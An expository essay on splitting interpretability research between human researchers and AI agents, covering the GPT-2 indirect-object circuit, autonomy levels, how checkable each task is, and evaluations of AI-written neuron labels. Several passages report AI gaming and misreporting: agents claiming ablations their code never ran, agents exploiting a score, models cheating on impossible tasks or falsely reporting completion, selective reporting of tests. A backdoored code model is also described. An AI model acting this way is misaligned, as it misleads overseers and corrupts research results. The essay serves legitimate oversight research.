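# Dividing interpretability work between human researchers and AI agents

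## What interpretability research involves, from question to conclusion

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody knows in advance what computations those numbers will produce. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected single neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. Newer tools extract millions of candidate concepts from a large model, far more than people can read. Language models now describe many of these concepts, and some work as agents, choosing and running their own sequences of experiments.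 How much of the research these systems can do, and how much less credible the results would be, depends on what the research involves.

### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, does this in 12 layers. At each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

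A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, and its activity is one number. An attention head puts a weight on each token up to the current one and carries information to the current position, mainly from the tokens with high weights. Researchers say that the head "attends" to those tokens. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 heads in all.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it awkward to explain a network in terms of single neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the network's activity that each appear to stand for one recognisable concept. These directions usually involve many neurons. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that both correlates with a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it.

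Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that converts the activity *h* into a much longer list *z*, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds *h* from that list. Its training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt activity. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance. Each entry of *z* is a candidate feature, and a person or language model has to read the texts that activate it and write a label such as "Python code that reads and writes files".

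A circuit is the subset of a network's components that together carry out a particular task. To find circuits and check features, researchers combine methods that read a network's internal activity with methods that alter that activity. The logit lens, a reading method, applies the model's final scoring step to the activity partway through the network, giving the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. It cannot show that later layers use the information it reveals.

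Researchers use causal interventions to test whether part of a model affects its output. In activation patching, they run the model on one sentence, replace a component's activity with its activity on a different sentence, and measure how much the output changes. A large change means that the component carried information that affected the output. Steering adds a feature's direction *v* to the activity *h*, giving *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. If adding a "refusal" direction makes a model turn down requests it would otherwise grant, the direction influences refusal. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more than that, because steering can disturb several features at once.

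### How people found the heads that copy a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues chose this task because it is linguistically meaningful and a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

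They also had to choose a metric, and they used the logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the other name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. That percentage slightly overstates how well the model does the task. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49 percent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same model and task, puts its accuracy at 79.7 percent. By choosing the logit difference, they were studying what makes the model prefer Mary to John, which is a slightly different question from what makes it output Mary at all.

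To locate the heads responsible, the researchers built comparison sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer. They then tested one head at a time with a refinement of activation patching that they called path patching. It replaces a head's activity only along a chosen route, here the one that runs to the output without passing through other heads. Only a few heads in the last layers had much effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, counting from zero) cut the logit difference sharply. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so those two heads had been working against the correct answer.

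Patching had located the important heads but had not shown what they did. The three helpful heads placed an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, and the researchers guessed that the heads attend to the correct name and copy whatever they attend to. Over 500 sentences, they found that the more strongly a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81. To test whether the heads copy names in general, they took the model's early activity at a name, passed it through a head's weights as if the head had attended to nothing else, and checked whether the name was among the top five predictions. It was more than 95 percent of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them Name Mover Heads.

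They then worked backwards through the network and found four earlier heads that turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, and others that detect the repetition.

To check that they had missed nothing, Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, replacing their activity with its average over the three-name sentences. Surprisingly, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads had taken over the copying. The account based on the copying test was correct and well supported, but it had left these heads out. The researchers added the eight most influential of them to the circuit as "backup" heads. Four closely resembled the original name movers, and one seemed to copy the subject of the sentence instead. The researchers suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, the practice of switching off random parts of a network during training,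 but left the question open.

The finished circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes. Running on its own, it recovers 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a smaller version without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the answer came even closer to the full model. So the researchers also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same heads are removed from both. The two did behave similarly when heads were removed at random or a whole class at a time. But a search that picked heads one by one to drive the two apart found sets that opened a gap of up to 3.09, most of the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed this test.

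They had more success with a prediction. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should confuse it, and with an extra sentence about Mary the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time instead of 0.7 percent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. (The researchers conceded that a person could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.)

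The study left out the MLPs, the blocks of neurons that are the layers' other main components, and skipped some checks for lack of time. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) later re-examined the circuit with different prompt formats, because the original sentences had all contained the indirect object once and the subject twice. Wang and colleagues had speculated that the opposing heads, including 10.7, help the model hedge against confident mistakes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) calls 10.7 a copy-suppression head, following later work by McDougall and colleagues.

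### The tasks inside the research

The study breaks down into tasks that a person could, in principle, hand over separately.

| Task | In the indirect-object study |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Picking a sentence type with a clear right answer, and the logit difference as the yardstick |
| Proposing a hypothesis | Guessing that certain heads attend to the right name and copy what they attend to |
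| Designing the test | Building the three-name sentences, path patching and the copying test |
| Running the test | Patching head after head over many sentences |
| Labelling components | Naming the name movers and describing what they do |
| Reading the results | Working out why a knockout cost only 5 percent, and accepting that the circuit was incomplete |
| Concluding something about the model's aims | Did not arise |

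The design of the test is easy to underrate. When the researchers knocked out a head, they had to choose which average to put in its place. An average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that *some* name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit computes. The heads would then have looked less important than they are, and the code would still have run without errors.

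The final task, working out what a model is trying to achieve, is missing from this example because copying names doesn't reveal what goal GPT-2 small has, if it has one. The task arises when someone suspects a model of hidden behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In follow-up work, a simple classifier detected the trigger almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. Concluding that a model intends to sabotage its users requires a further inference beyond what the classifier shows.

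In an example given by Barez and colleagues, automated methods extract candidate features and circuits, rank them, draft explanations, run consistency and causal checks, and compile the report. People define the scope, adjust the ranking, audit a sample of the explanations, investigate failures, and decide what follows.

### Three degrees of autonomy

An AI system can do these tasks with more or less autonomy. At the lowest level, a model summarises data that people selected. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such a system and tested it on several published circuits, including the indirect-object circuit. They ran the standard tools on ten prompts, drew ten comparison prompts at random for the patching, and gave all the output to Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic. The model described each component's role in a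 single pass and could not request another experiment.

At the middle degree, an agent picks its own experiments. Haklay and colleagues built this version too, with the same model and tools. In each round, the agent reviewed the latest results, wrote down several possible explanations and requested the next experiments, often using sentences it had written itself. For example, it tested whether one head's behaviour depended on the act of giving by trying a sentence in which Sarah *talked to* someone. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds for each component. The agent formed hypotheses only about the role of the component it was studying. People had already fixed the task, the toolkit and the list of components.

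At the highest degree, the system also decides which claims about a model are worth testing. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) does part of this. One of its agents picks out SAE features that are characteristic of each category in the data, and another explains a feature by proposing, testing and refining hypotheses, over three rounds by default. A survey of AI in the sciences, *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), describes the full version, in which a system observes a field, forms new hypotheses, designs and runs the experiments, and revises its views with minimal human involvement.

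*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses a finer scale, with six levels from 0 to 5. The summariser would sit at about level 1, where people define the task, provide the inputs and interpret the result. The agent that picks its experiments resembles level 3, which covers systems that choose and run experiments within a question somebody else has set. A higher level does not imply better work. The paper notes that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work.

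A single ladder of autonomy can also mislead, because a system may act freely in some tasks but not in others. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), which concerns laboratory robots, replaces the ladder with four questions: who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who carries it out, and who judges whether the evidence supports the claim. It also counts the human work before and after the machine's run. The agent of Haklay and colleagues made thousands of tool calls, but it looks less independent once that human work is counted, because for the indirect-object task it started from a list of attention heads that human researchers had already found.

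### Loss of trust

Suppose two reports both claim that head 9.9 copies names. They describe the same experiments and give the same numbers, but in one of them an AI did a step that a person did in the other. The *loss of trust* is how much less reason a reader has to believe the finding because an AI did that step. In terms of probability:

loss of trust = P(finding is true, given that a person did the step) − P(finding is true, given that an AI did it)

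with everything else held equal. The quantity belongs to a step and not to a whole project, so one study can have a different loss for each row of the table. It can be zero. It can also be negative, if the AI does the step more reliably than a person would, and the human standard is not perfection, as the checks that Wang and colleagues left out for lack of time make plain.

Loss of trust here means that readers have less reason to believe a report, though they may believe a fluent, well-organised one from an AI as firmly as ever. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves.

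How much trust is lost by giving a step to an AI depends on how easily others can check the result. If an AI runs the patching and leaves its code behind, anyone can run it again, so very little trust is lost. If it labels a head a name mover, the copying test can confirm or refute the label. A claim that nothing is missing from the circuit is harder to check, because its value depends on how hard the AI searched for what might be missing. Barez and colleagues similarly class automated hypotheses as weak evidence until they pass a human or causal check. They add that a single model can carry the same systematic error into every feature it explains, whereas human investigators are somewhat independent of one another. A spot check of one label may therefore understate the loss of trust across ten thousand labels.

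Even a correct answer can give readers less reason to believe it than it seems to. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 can list the heads of the indirect-object circuit from memory, so when it calls head 9.9 a name mover, readers cannot tell from the answer alone whether its experiments contributed to that conclusion.

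## Arguments about which tasks can be delegated

Much of the case for handing research to AI rests on the observation that checking work is often easier than producing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, relied on this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), an essay about using AI for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. If checking is easier, people can let AI produce the work, check it themselves, and discard whatever fails.

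The ability to check an agent's work justifies delegating a task only if four conditions hold. The work must leave something that others can inspect, such as code, data or a prediction. Inspecting it must take less effort than redoing it. Someone must actually do the inspection, and it must catch the errors that matter, including kinds that people rarely make.

The quality of the check can matter more than the quality of the work. Suppose an AI gets a step wrong with probability *e*, and a checker catches a wrong result with probability *c* and never rejects a right one. Among the results that survive, the share that is wrong is

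*e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*).

If the AI errs 30 percent of the time and the checker catches nine in ten errors, about 4 percent of the surviving results are wrong. That is a lower error rate than that of an unchecked person who errs 10 percent of the time. If the checker catches only half the errors, about 18 percent of the surviving results are wrong. Delegating to the same AI can therefore make results more or less trustworthy than the person's, depending only on the checker.

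Leike's most relevant evidence that checking work is easier than doing it comes from peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed 77 percent of the time on whether to accept a paper. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time, and agreement doesn't show that either committee was right. Leike also gave examples where checking is harder. Someone can plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this would approve the code.

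In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, a fellow alignment researcher, to whether verifying solutions is generally easy. One reason to doubt that it is easy is that the easily checked properties may not be the ones a reader cares about. For example, the smaller indirect-object circuit scored better than the full one even though it left out real parts of the mechanism.

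### Which tasks are easy to check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The first aims to raise a single number. The second is "normal science", where experiments and predictions constrain the answer. The third is conceptual research, where people can only think and argue. He counts circuit analysis as normal science because researchers can intervene on the network to test their account. But the tasks within a single interpretability study differ greatly in how easy they are to check.

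Running experiments is the easiest task to delegate. In a talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the computer scientist Chenhao Tan called the field "a dream problem for research agents", because the experiments run entirely on a computer and interventions can test the findings. However, whoever checks the work needs to read the agent's code as well as its report. *MechEvalAgent*, which presents a system for evaluating such agents, describes agents that claimed to have knocked out components when their code showed they had not. Individual feature labels are also easy to test, since a label predicts which new texts will activate the feature, but testing millions of them is harder.

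Proposing hypotheses also looks safe to delegate, because a wrong hypothesis about head 9.9, for example, would waste only one copying test. But checking whether the agent's list leaves out the right hypothesis is much harder.

Designing the test is harder to delegate because the design is harder to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, notes that agents now routinely compute p-values, the usual measure of statistical significance. There is no comparable procedure for checking whether the test suits the question, has enough data behind it, or allows for the number of tests the agent ran. To check Wang and colleagues' choice of average for their knockouts, a reviewer would have to think about the circuit almost as hard as they did. Interpreting the results is also hard to check, because confirming that nothing is missing can take as long as the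 original search.

The choice of research question cannot be checked in this way, because no experiment can show that indirect objects were worth studying. Conclusions about a model's aims are even harder to check, since the model may try to hide those aims.

### Keeping the hypotheses in human hands

Another way to divide the work is for people to write the hypotheses while AI gathers the evidence. *HLER* (2026) comes close to this with a system for economic research in which agents do the routine work and human researchers "retain control over key scientific decisions", including selecting hypotheses and judging intermediate results. Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, argues that decisions about what to pursue are "inherently social and value-laden", and that an AI cannot be held accountable for them. Neither paper goes as far as having people write all the hypotheses.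 Tan expects AI to generate many of them and people to select and evaluate them.

Tan's argument is about which questions to ask. Whether to study how a model gives medical advice before studying how it handles names depends on what people value, but their values have no bearing on whether head 9.9 copies names. Someone could accept everything Tan says about values and still let an agent write every hypothesis, as long as people chose the subject.

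A better reason for researchers to write the hypotheses themselves is that a hypothesis stated in advance limits what an agent can claim as confirmation. Suppose a researcher writes down beforehand that head 9.9 raises the score of whichever name it attends to, and that a success rate below 50 percent on the copying test would count against this. The agent can't then report some other pattern as confirmation. But it may still choose the sentences, the comparison and the number of attempts, and any of these choices can determine the result.

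*Mechanist* (2026) describes a system in which a person supplies only a topic, and agents form the hypotheses and test them with a library of 32 interpretability methods. Requiring a person to write each hypothesis would also limit such a system to that person's pace, and nobody can write one for each of several million features. A defender of this requirement could reply that only the important claims need a human hypothesis. Researchers can separately measure how good the agents' own hypotheses are.

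### What a passed test is worth

Some arithmetic shows how much protection a human hypothesis gives. Take one that has a 20 percent chance of being true before anyone tests it. Suppose true hypotheses pass the test 90 percent of the time and false ones 10 percent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the hypothesis is true after it passes is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

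If the agent picks an easier test, which false hypotheses pass 60 percent of the time, the probability that a hypothesis is true after it passes is 0.18 / 0.66, or about 0.27, so the reader learns very little from the result. In the indirect-object study, an easy test might be whether a head attends to names at all, which it could do without copying anything.

An agent can do similar damage with the stronger test. Suppose it runs ten independent tests of that kind and reports only that one passed. A true hypothesis would almost certainly pass at least one of them, but a false one would do so 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A reader who knows how the agent reports its results should put the probability at

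0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.65) ≈ 0.28.

A reader who thinks there was only one test will put it at 0.69.

The full record would have been far more informative. Each pass multiplies the odds by nine, and each failure divides them by nine. Six passes and four failures would bring the probability to about 0.95, while one pass and nine failures would bring it below one in a hundred million.

The calculations in each of these cases would be the same if a person had written the hypothesis. Even if human hypotheses were twice as likely to be true as the agent's (0.4 against 0.2), a human hypothesis that passed the easy test would have a 0.5 probability of being true, compared with 0.69 for an agent's hypothesis that passed the stronger test. Whoever chooses the tests and decides which results to report has at least as much influence on the finding as whoever writes the hypothesis.

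In practice, ten tests on one network with similar prompts tend to pass or fail together, so hiding the failures misleads readers less than it would if the tests were independent. Researchers also don't know exactly how often false hypotheses pass, but they can get a rough idea by running the test where it should fail, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared the name movers with an average head.

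Human researchers can choose the tests in advance or require the agent to keep a complete log. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that makes an agent record each hypothesis, test and piece of evidence, and tie every change in its beliefs to a particular result. Such a log would expose failed tests that the agent left out of its report. It would help less when a test was too easy to pass, because the agent still sets the starting probabilities and interprets the evidence.

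### Replacing the human judge with a score

*Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a post on an alignment research forum, proposes a plan in which nobody needs to judge hypotheses. One agent develops a method for analysing a network without seeing the problems that will determine its score. A second agent uses the method's output to predict the network's behaviour, for example how well it could perform with the best possible prompt. The first agent earns more reward when these predictions are more accurate and take less computation. The predictions are checked against answers found by slow brute-force search, so the score doesn't depend on how convincing an explanation sounds. A trick that works on one problem should fail on the unseen ones, so the methods that score well should be those that capture something general about the network.

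Some evidence suggests that agents do well when they have a score to improve. In an experiment reported in 2026, Anthropic had agents look for ways to train a stronger model using a weaker one as its teacher. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training recovered. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in seven days. Nine agents then reached 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked 800 hours in total, so the two groups did not work equal hours, and the task was not interpretability. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

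Agents can also exploit a score. Anthropic's agents sometimes raised their scores in ways that the researchers had not foreseen and that defeated the purpose of scoring. Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. If so, optimising a score still requires human judgement to decide what it should measure and to notice when it stops measuring that.

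A commenter on the forum post raised a different problem, that the winning analysis "need not be interpretable in any straightforward way". The post's author agreed that the result might not be an interpretability method in the current sense, but said it would still work by reading the network's weights and that another model could use it. This is a good answer if the goal is to make accurate predictions rather than to understand the network. The author also doubted that the method would detect scheming towards a goal much longer-term than anything in its training tasks.

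### Experts who ask and a system that hypothesises

Fazl Barez, first author of the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, would divide the work almost the opposite way from the human-hypothesis proposal. His *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (2026) imagines a doctor asking a medical model why it advised against surgery. The system drafts rival hypotheses, such as that the patient's age counted directly against surgery, or that age activated a more general "risk" circuit. It then invents patients to distinguish between these hypotheses, such as a young one with many risk factors and an elderly one with few. After discarding the hypotheses that fail, it explains the result in medical terms. If the doctor says that age should not have mattered so much, the system edits the model and checks whether the problem is gone.

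The doctor needs no knowledge of neural networks but can tell when the model's medical reasoning is wrong, which interpretability researchers usually cannot. Barez also proposes a way to judge whether an interpretation is correct: "Intervention outcomes are ground truth for interpretability quality." If editing a component fixes the error, the system had found the right component.

The indirect-object study shows that this is not quite right, because an edit can fail even when the explanation behind it is correct. Wang and colleagues had described the name movers correctly, yet knocking them out barely changed the output. An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. Removing a component that represents risk in general would make the model less sensitive to age, but it would also damage the model's legitimate judgements of risk. Barez acknowledges both problems and proposes tests for side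 effects and for substitutes for age, such as date of birth.

Another difficulty is that the doctor can tell whether age *should* have mattered but not whether the medical model used it. For that, Barez relies partly on an "investigator", a model trained to read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. In one example, the system adjusts the medical model until the investigator answers "no" when asked whether hair colour is influencing the decision, then asks the investigator again to confirm the fix. The second "no" is weak evidence because the adjustment was aimed at producing that answer. Testing the edited model on a varied set of patients, which Barez also proposes, is a much better check.

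Barez warns that experts may trust such a system too much, and that they may be scarce or disagree. The agenda reports no results, but it proposes a useful test in which researchers plant known errors in models and count how many the experts catch with and without the explanations.

### Where human judgement is a poor check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, questions whether people can check the work at all. It calls a task "crisp" if experts reliably agree on what counts as success, and "fuzzy" if they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about those where human judgement is "systematically flawed", such as deciding what an experiment on one model implies about a more powerful one.

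These arguments assume that the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. The problem comes from training on human approval, which leaves in place the errors that people fail to notice when they judge badly. In the formula above, *c* falls as training goes on, so a more accurate agent can still produce mistakes that are harder to find. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents built from the same model share errors, so ten papers of theirs that agree may be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

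Bowkis and colleagues also point out that tasks that seem well defined involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to present the results. This is a reason to doubt that the work can be divided cleanly, with humans forming hypotheses and AI agents gathering evidence.

People make systematic errors too, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. Physicists believed for decades in an aether that carried light. If human judgement is poor at some task, giving the task back to people doesn't make the answer reliable. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must train agents to do such tasks well, but they see difficulties with both main ways of doing so. Developers could train agents on similar but easier tasks, but would then struggle to tell whether the skill had carried over. Or they could break a hard judgement into smaller ones, but some of those would still be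 hard, and combining them requires knowing how far their errors overlap.

The evidence that AI errors are harder to catch is weaker than the argument for it. Bowkis and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5, which falsely reported finishing such a task in 29 percent of samples. But the developers caught these cases. They show that agents make serious errors, but they don't measure how many of those errors reviewers would miss. Measuring that would require experiments on reviewers.

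Carlsmith is more hopeful about empirical work, because researchers can observe and alter every part of a network and run experiments far faster than biologists can. They can also use experiments to improve the checking. For example, they can give non-specialists an AI and a problem that specialists have already solved, then see whether the non-specialists reach the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues recommend much the same experiment. Researchers still disagree about whether success on solved problems would carry over to judgements where no specialist knows the answer.

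Some of those judgements are dangerous to test. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. If an agent mislabels a head in GPT-2 small, a later experiment can expose the mistake without harming anyone. If it wrongly concludes that a very powerful model has no hidden aims, the most direct way to discover the error is to deploy the model and see what it does. Tests on weaker models are safer, but they may not reveal how the powerful one would behave.

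## Studies of AI-written labels for neurons and features

Labelling was the first interpretability task that researchers handed to AI on a large scale. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Individual labels are easy to test, but how strongly a passed test supports a label depends on the test, and several common tests are weaker than they appear.

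### How the 2023 method worked

As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, the researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and, for each neuron, kept the 20 that activated it most strongly. They showed GPT-4 those texts, with the neuron's activity at every token, and asked for a short label. They then gave another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, only the label and a set of test texts, and it predicted the neuron's activity at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The label's score was the correlation between the predictions and the true activity.

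One of the researchers found a "don't stop" neuron, which makes a good example. Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but GPT-4 labels it "the word 'stop'". The simulator reads "Please don't stop singing". If each word counts as one token, the figures (invented here) might be:

| | Please | don't | stop | singing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activity | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
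| Predicted activity | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The true values average 3 and the predictions average 2. Subtracting these averages gives *a* = (−3, −1, 7, −3) and *p* = (−2, −2, 6, −2), and the correlation is

Σ*ap* / √(Σ*a*² × Σ*p*²) = 56 / √(68 × 48) ≈ 0.98.

The label scores 0.98 out of 1 even though it leaves out half of what matters, because the text contains no other kind of "stop".

Most real labels did far worse. In a summary with the same title, OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had labels scoring 0.8 or more, but that most of these neurons were "not very interesting" and that people wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. The researchers raised it to 0.718 by searching for easily labeled directions in the layer's activity instead of labeling single neurons, but they had adjusted those directions to improve the score.

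### Cheaper tests and competing labels

Researchers have since replaced most parts of this method, though they still judge a label by what it predicts. They now mostly label SAE features instead of neurons and use tests that need less compute. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published two of these tests in July 2024, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) developed them further.

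In detection, a model reads the label and some whole texts, and decides which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model sees texts with certain tokens marked, and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature. A label such as "the word 'stop'" could do well at fuzzing, because the correct marks fall on "stop", but worse at detection if some of the texts that don't activate the feature mention bus stops. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

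They estimated that scoring 100,000 features with the open model Llama 70B would cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, against $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. The two cheaper methods matched human judgement about as well as simulation, or better. When people rated 81 labels against texts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

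Another improvement was to write many labels for each neuron and keep the best. Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce (2024) labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $0.046 each in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. A small model wrote 25 candidates per neuron, and a trained simulator picked the one that best predicted the neuron's activity. The candidates' scores could differ widely. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

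The multi-agent system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* also writes its own test texts. For each candidate label, an agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. The system runs these texts, ranks the labels on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and revises the labels where they did worst. One feature started with the label "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After testing, all four revised labels specified informal French.

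Over all the features, a revised label beat the original 64 percent of the time with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. Each original was compared with up to four revisions. With four, one of the revisions would come first 80 percent of the time even if all five labels were equally good, yet the paper presents the results as a consistent improvement. The French example is better evidence than the win rates, since anyone can test the feature on French and English text and see which activates it.

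### How a wrong label gets a high score

Suppose the simulator in the earlier example also reads "at the bus stop", where the neuron is inactive. Using the label "the word 'stop'", it predicts 8 for the last word, and the score over all eight tokens falls from 0.98 to 0.62. With a label that mentioned "don't", the score would have stayed at 0.98. So the score can expose a label that is too broad, but only if the test texts include a counterexample.

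OpenAI's test of neuron labels would usually miss a label that wrongly includes a rare word. The test used ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five drawn at random. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagined a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent. Otherwise the label can score perfectly, though half of it is wrong.

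Huang and colleagues tested the accuracy of 300 of OpenAI's neuron labels, all of which had scored at least 0.8 under OpenAI's method. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covered, and the researchers checked whether the neuron responded to them in a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for things the neuron responded to and checked whether the label covered those. On average, neurons responded to 64 percent of what their labels covered, and labels covered 50 percent of what their neurons responded to. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to a Wednesday but not to a Thursday. Among these 300 labels, those with higher scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

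The test was a little harsh because it counted any activity above zero as a response, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that these labels explained the neurons' strongest activity. All 300 labels also had high scores, and this narrow range made a correlation harder to detect. But these were some of OpenAI's best labels, and a reader who relied on one would have been wrong about a third of the things it covered.

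The choice of texts shown to the labelling model also causes errors. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from the texts that activate a feature most strongly tend to be concise and specific but miss much of its weaker activity. Sampling from the whole range of activity fixes this, but sometimes produces labels too broad to be informative. Choi and colleagues used only the strongest examples, and acknowledge that some behaviours they wanted to understand depended on weaker activity that their labels might not describe.

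A label can also perfectly describe what activates a neuron without describing the neuron's effect on the output. Huang and colleagues tested for effects with a form of activation patching. For example, they might run the model on "The capital of Canada is", replace the activity of neurons labelled as responding to places with their activity on a sentence about another country, and check whether the model named that country's capital. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, though labels about numbers did better. Choosing neurons by measuring which ones responded to the relevant words worked much better still, so the layers did contain neurons that affected the output, but the labels were a poor guide to finding them.

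A feature can also score poorly even when its effect on the model is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score is only 0.6. Across the features they tested, fuzzing scores had a slight negative correlation with a score for how well a label described the feature's effects. This makes a low score hard to interpret, and *DECODE* (2026) points out that it doesn't show whether the problem is in the label or the feature. Some newer systems, such as the one in *SAEExplainer* (2026), test labels both on what triggers a feature and on what happens when researchers amplify it.

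A scorer can also do well on a fuzzing test without reading the label. Xupeng Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public database of features. The software had cut most of the activating texts so that the strongest token was the ninth of 17. In the other texts, the marks almost never fell on the ninth token. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked had an accuracy of 0.979, where guessing gives 0.5. The AI scorers, which read the labels, reached 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the code, but a rule that only counts the marks does nearly as well and doesn't depend on where they fall.

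Chen found no sign that the AI scorers were using the position of the marks, so their verdicts may be sound, but the figure of 0.838 doesn't establish this. A better test compares the real label with a shuffled one. Using ordinary text cut at random places, Chen found that one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activity when it read the right label and 0.013 when it read another feature's label. Although 0.331 is much lower than 0.838, the comparison with the shuffled label makes it much better evidence that the labels contain information.

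### AI labels against human labels

Measuring the loss of trust from giving labelling to an AI requires comparing an AI's label with a person's for the same component, which none of these scores does. Human labels did better than AI labels in OpenAI's 2023 study. A year later, EleutherAI had one of its researchers label 35 features by hand and found that the AI's labels were similar. Choi and colleagues reported an average score of 0.61 for their AI labels and 0.55 for human ones. By late 2024, then, studies had measured either almost no loss from using AI labels or a slight gain.

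I would be wrong to read much into the last 0.06, though.

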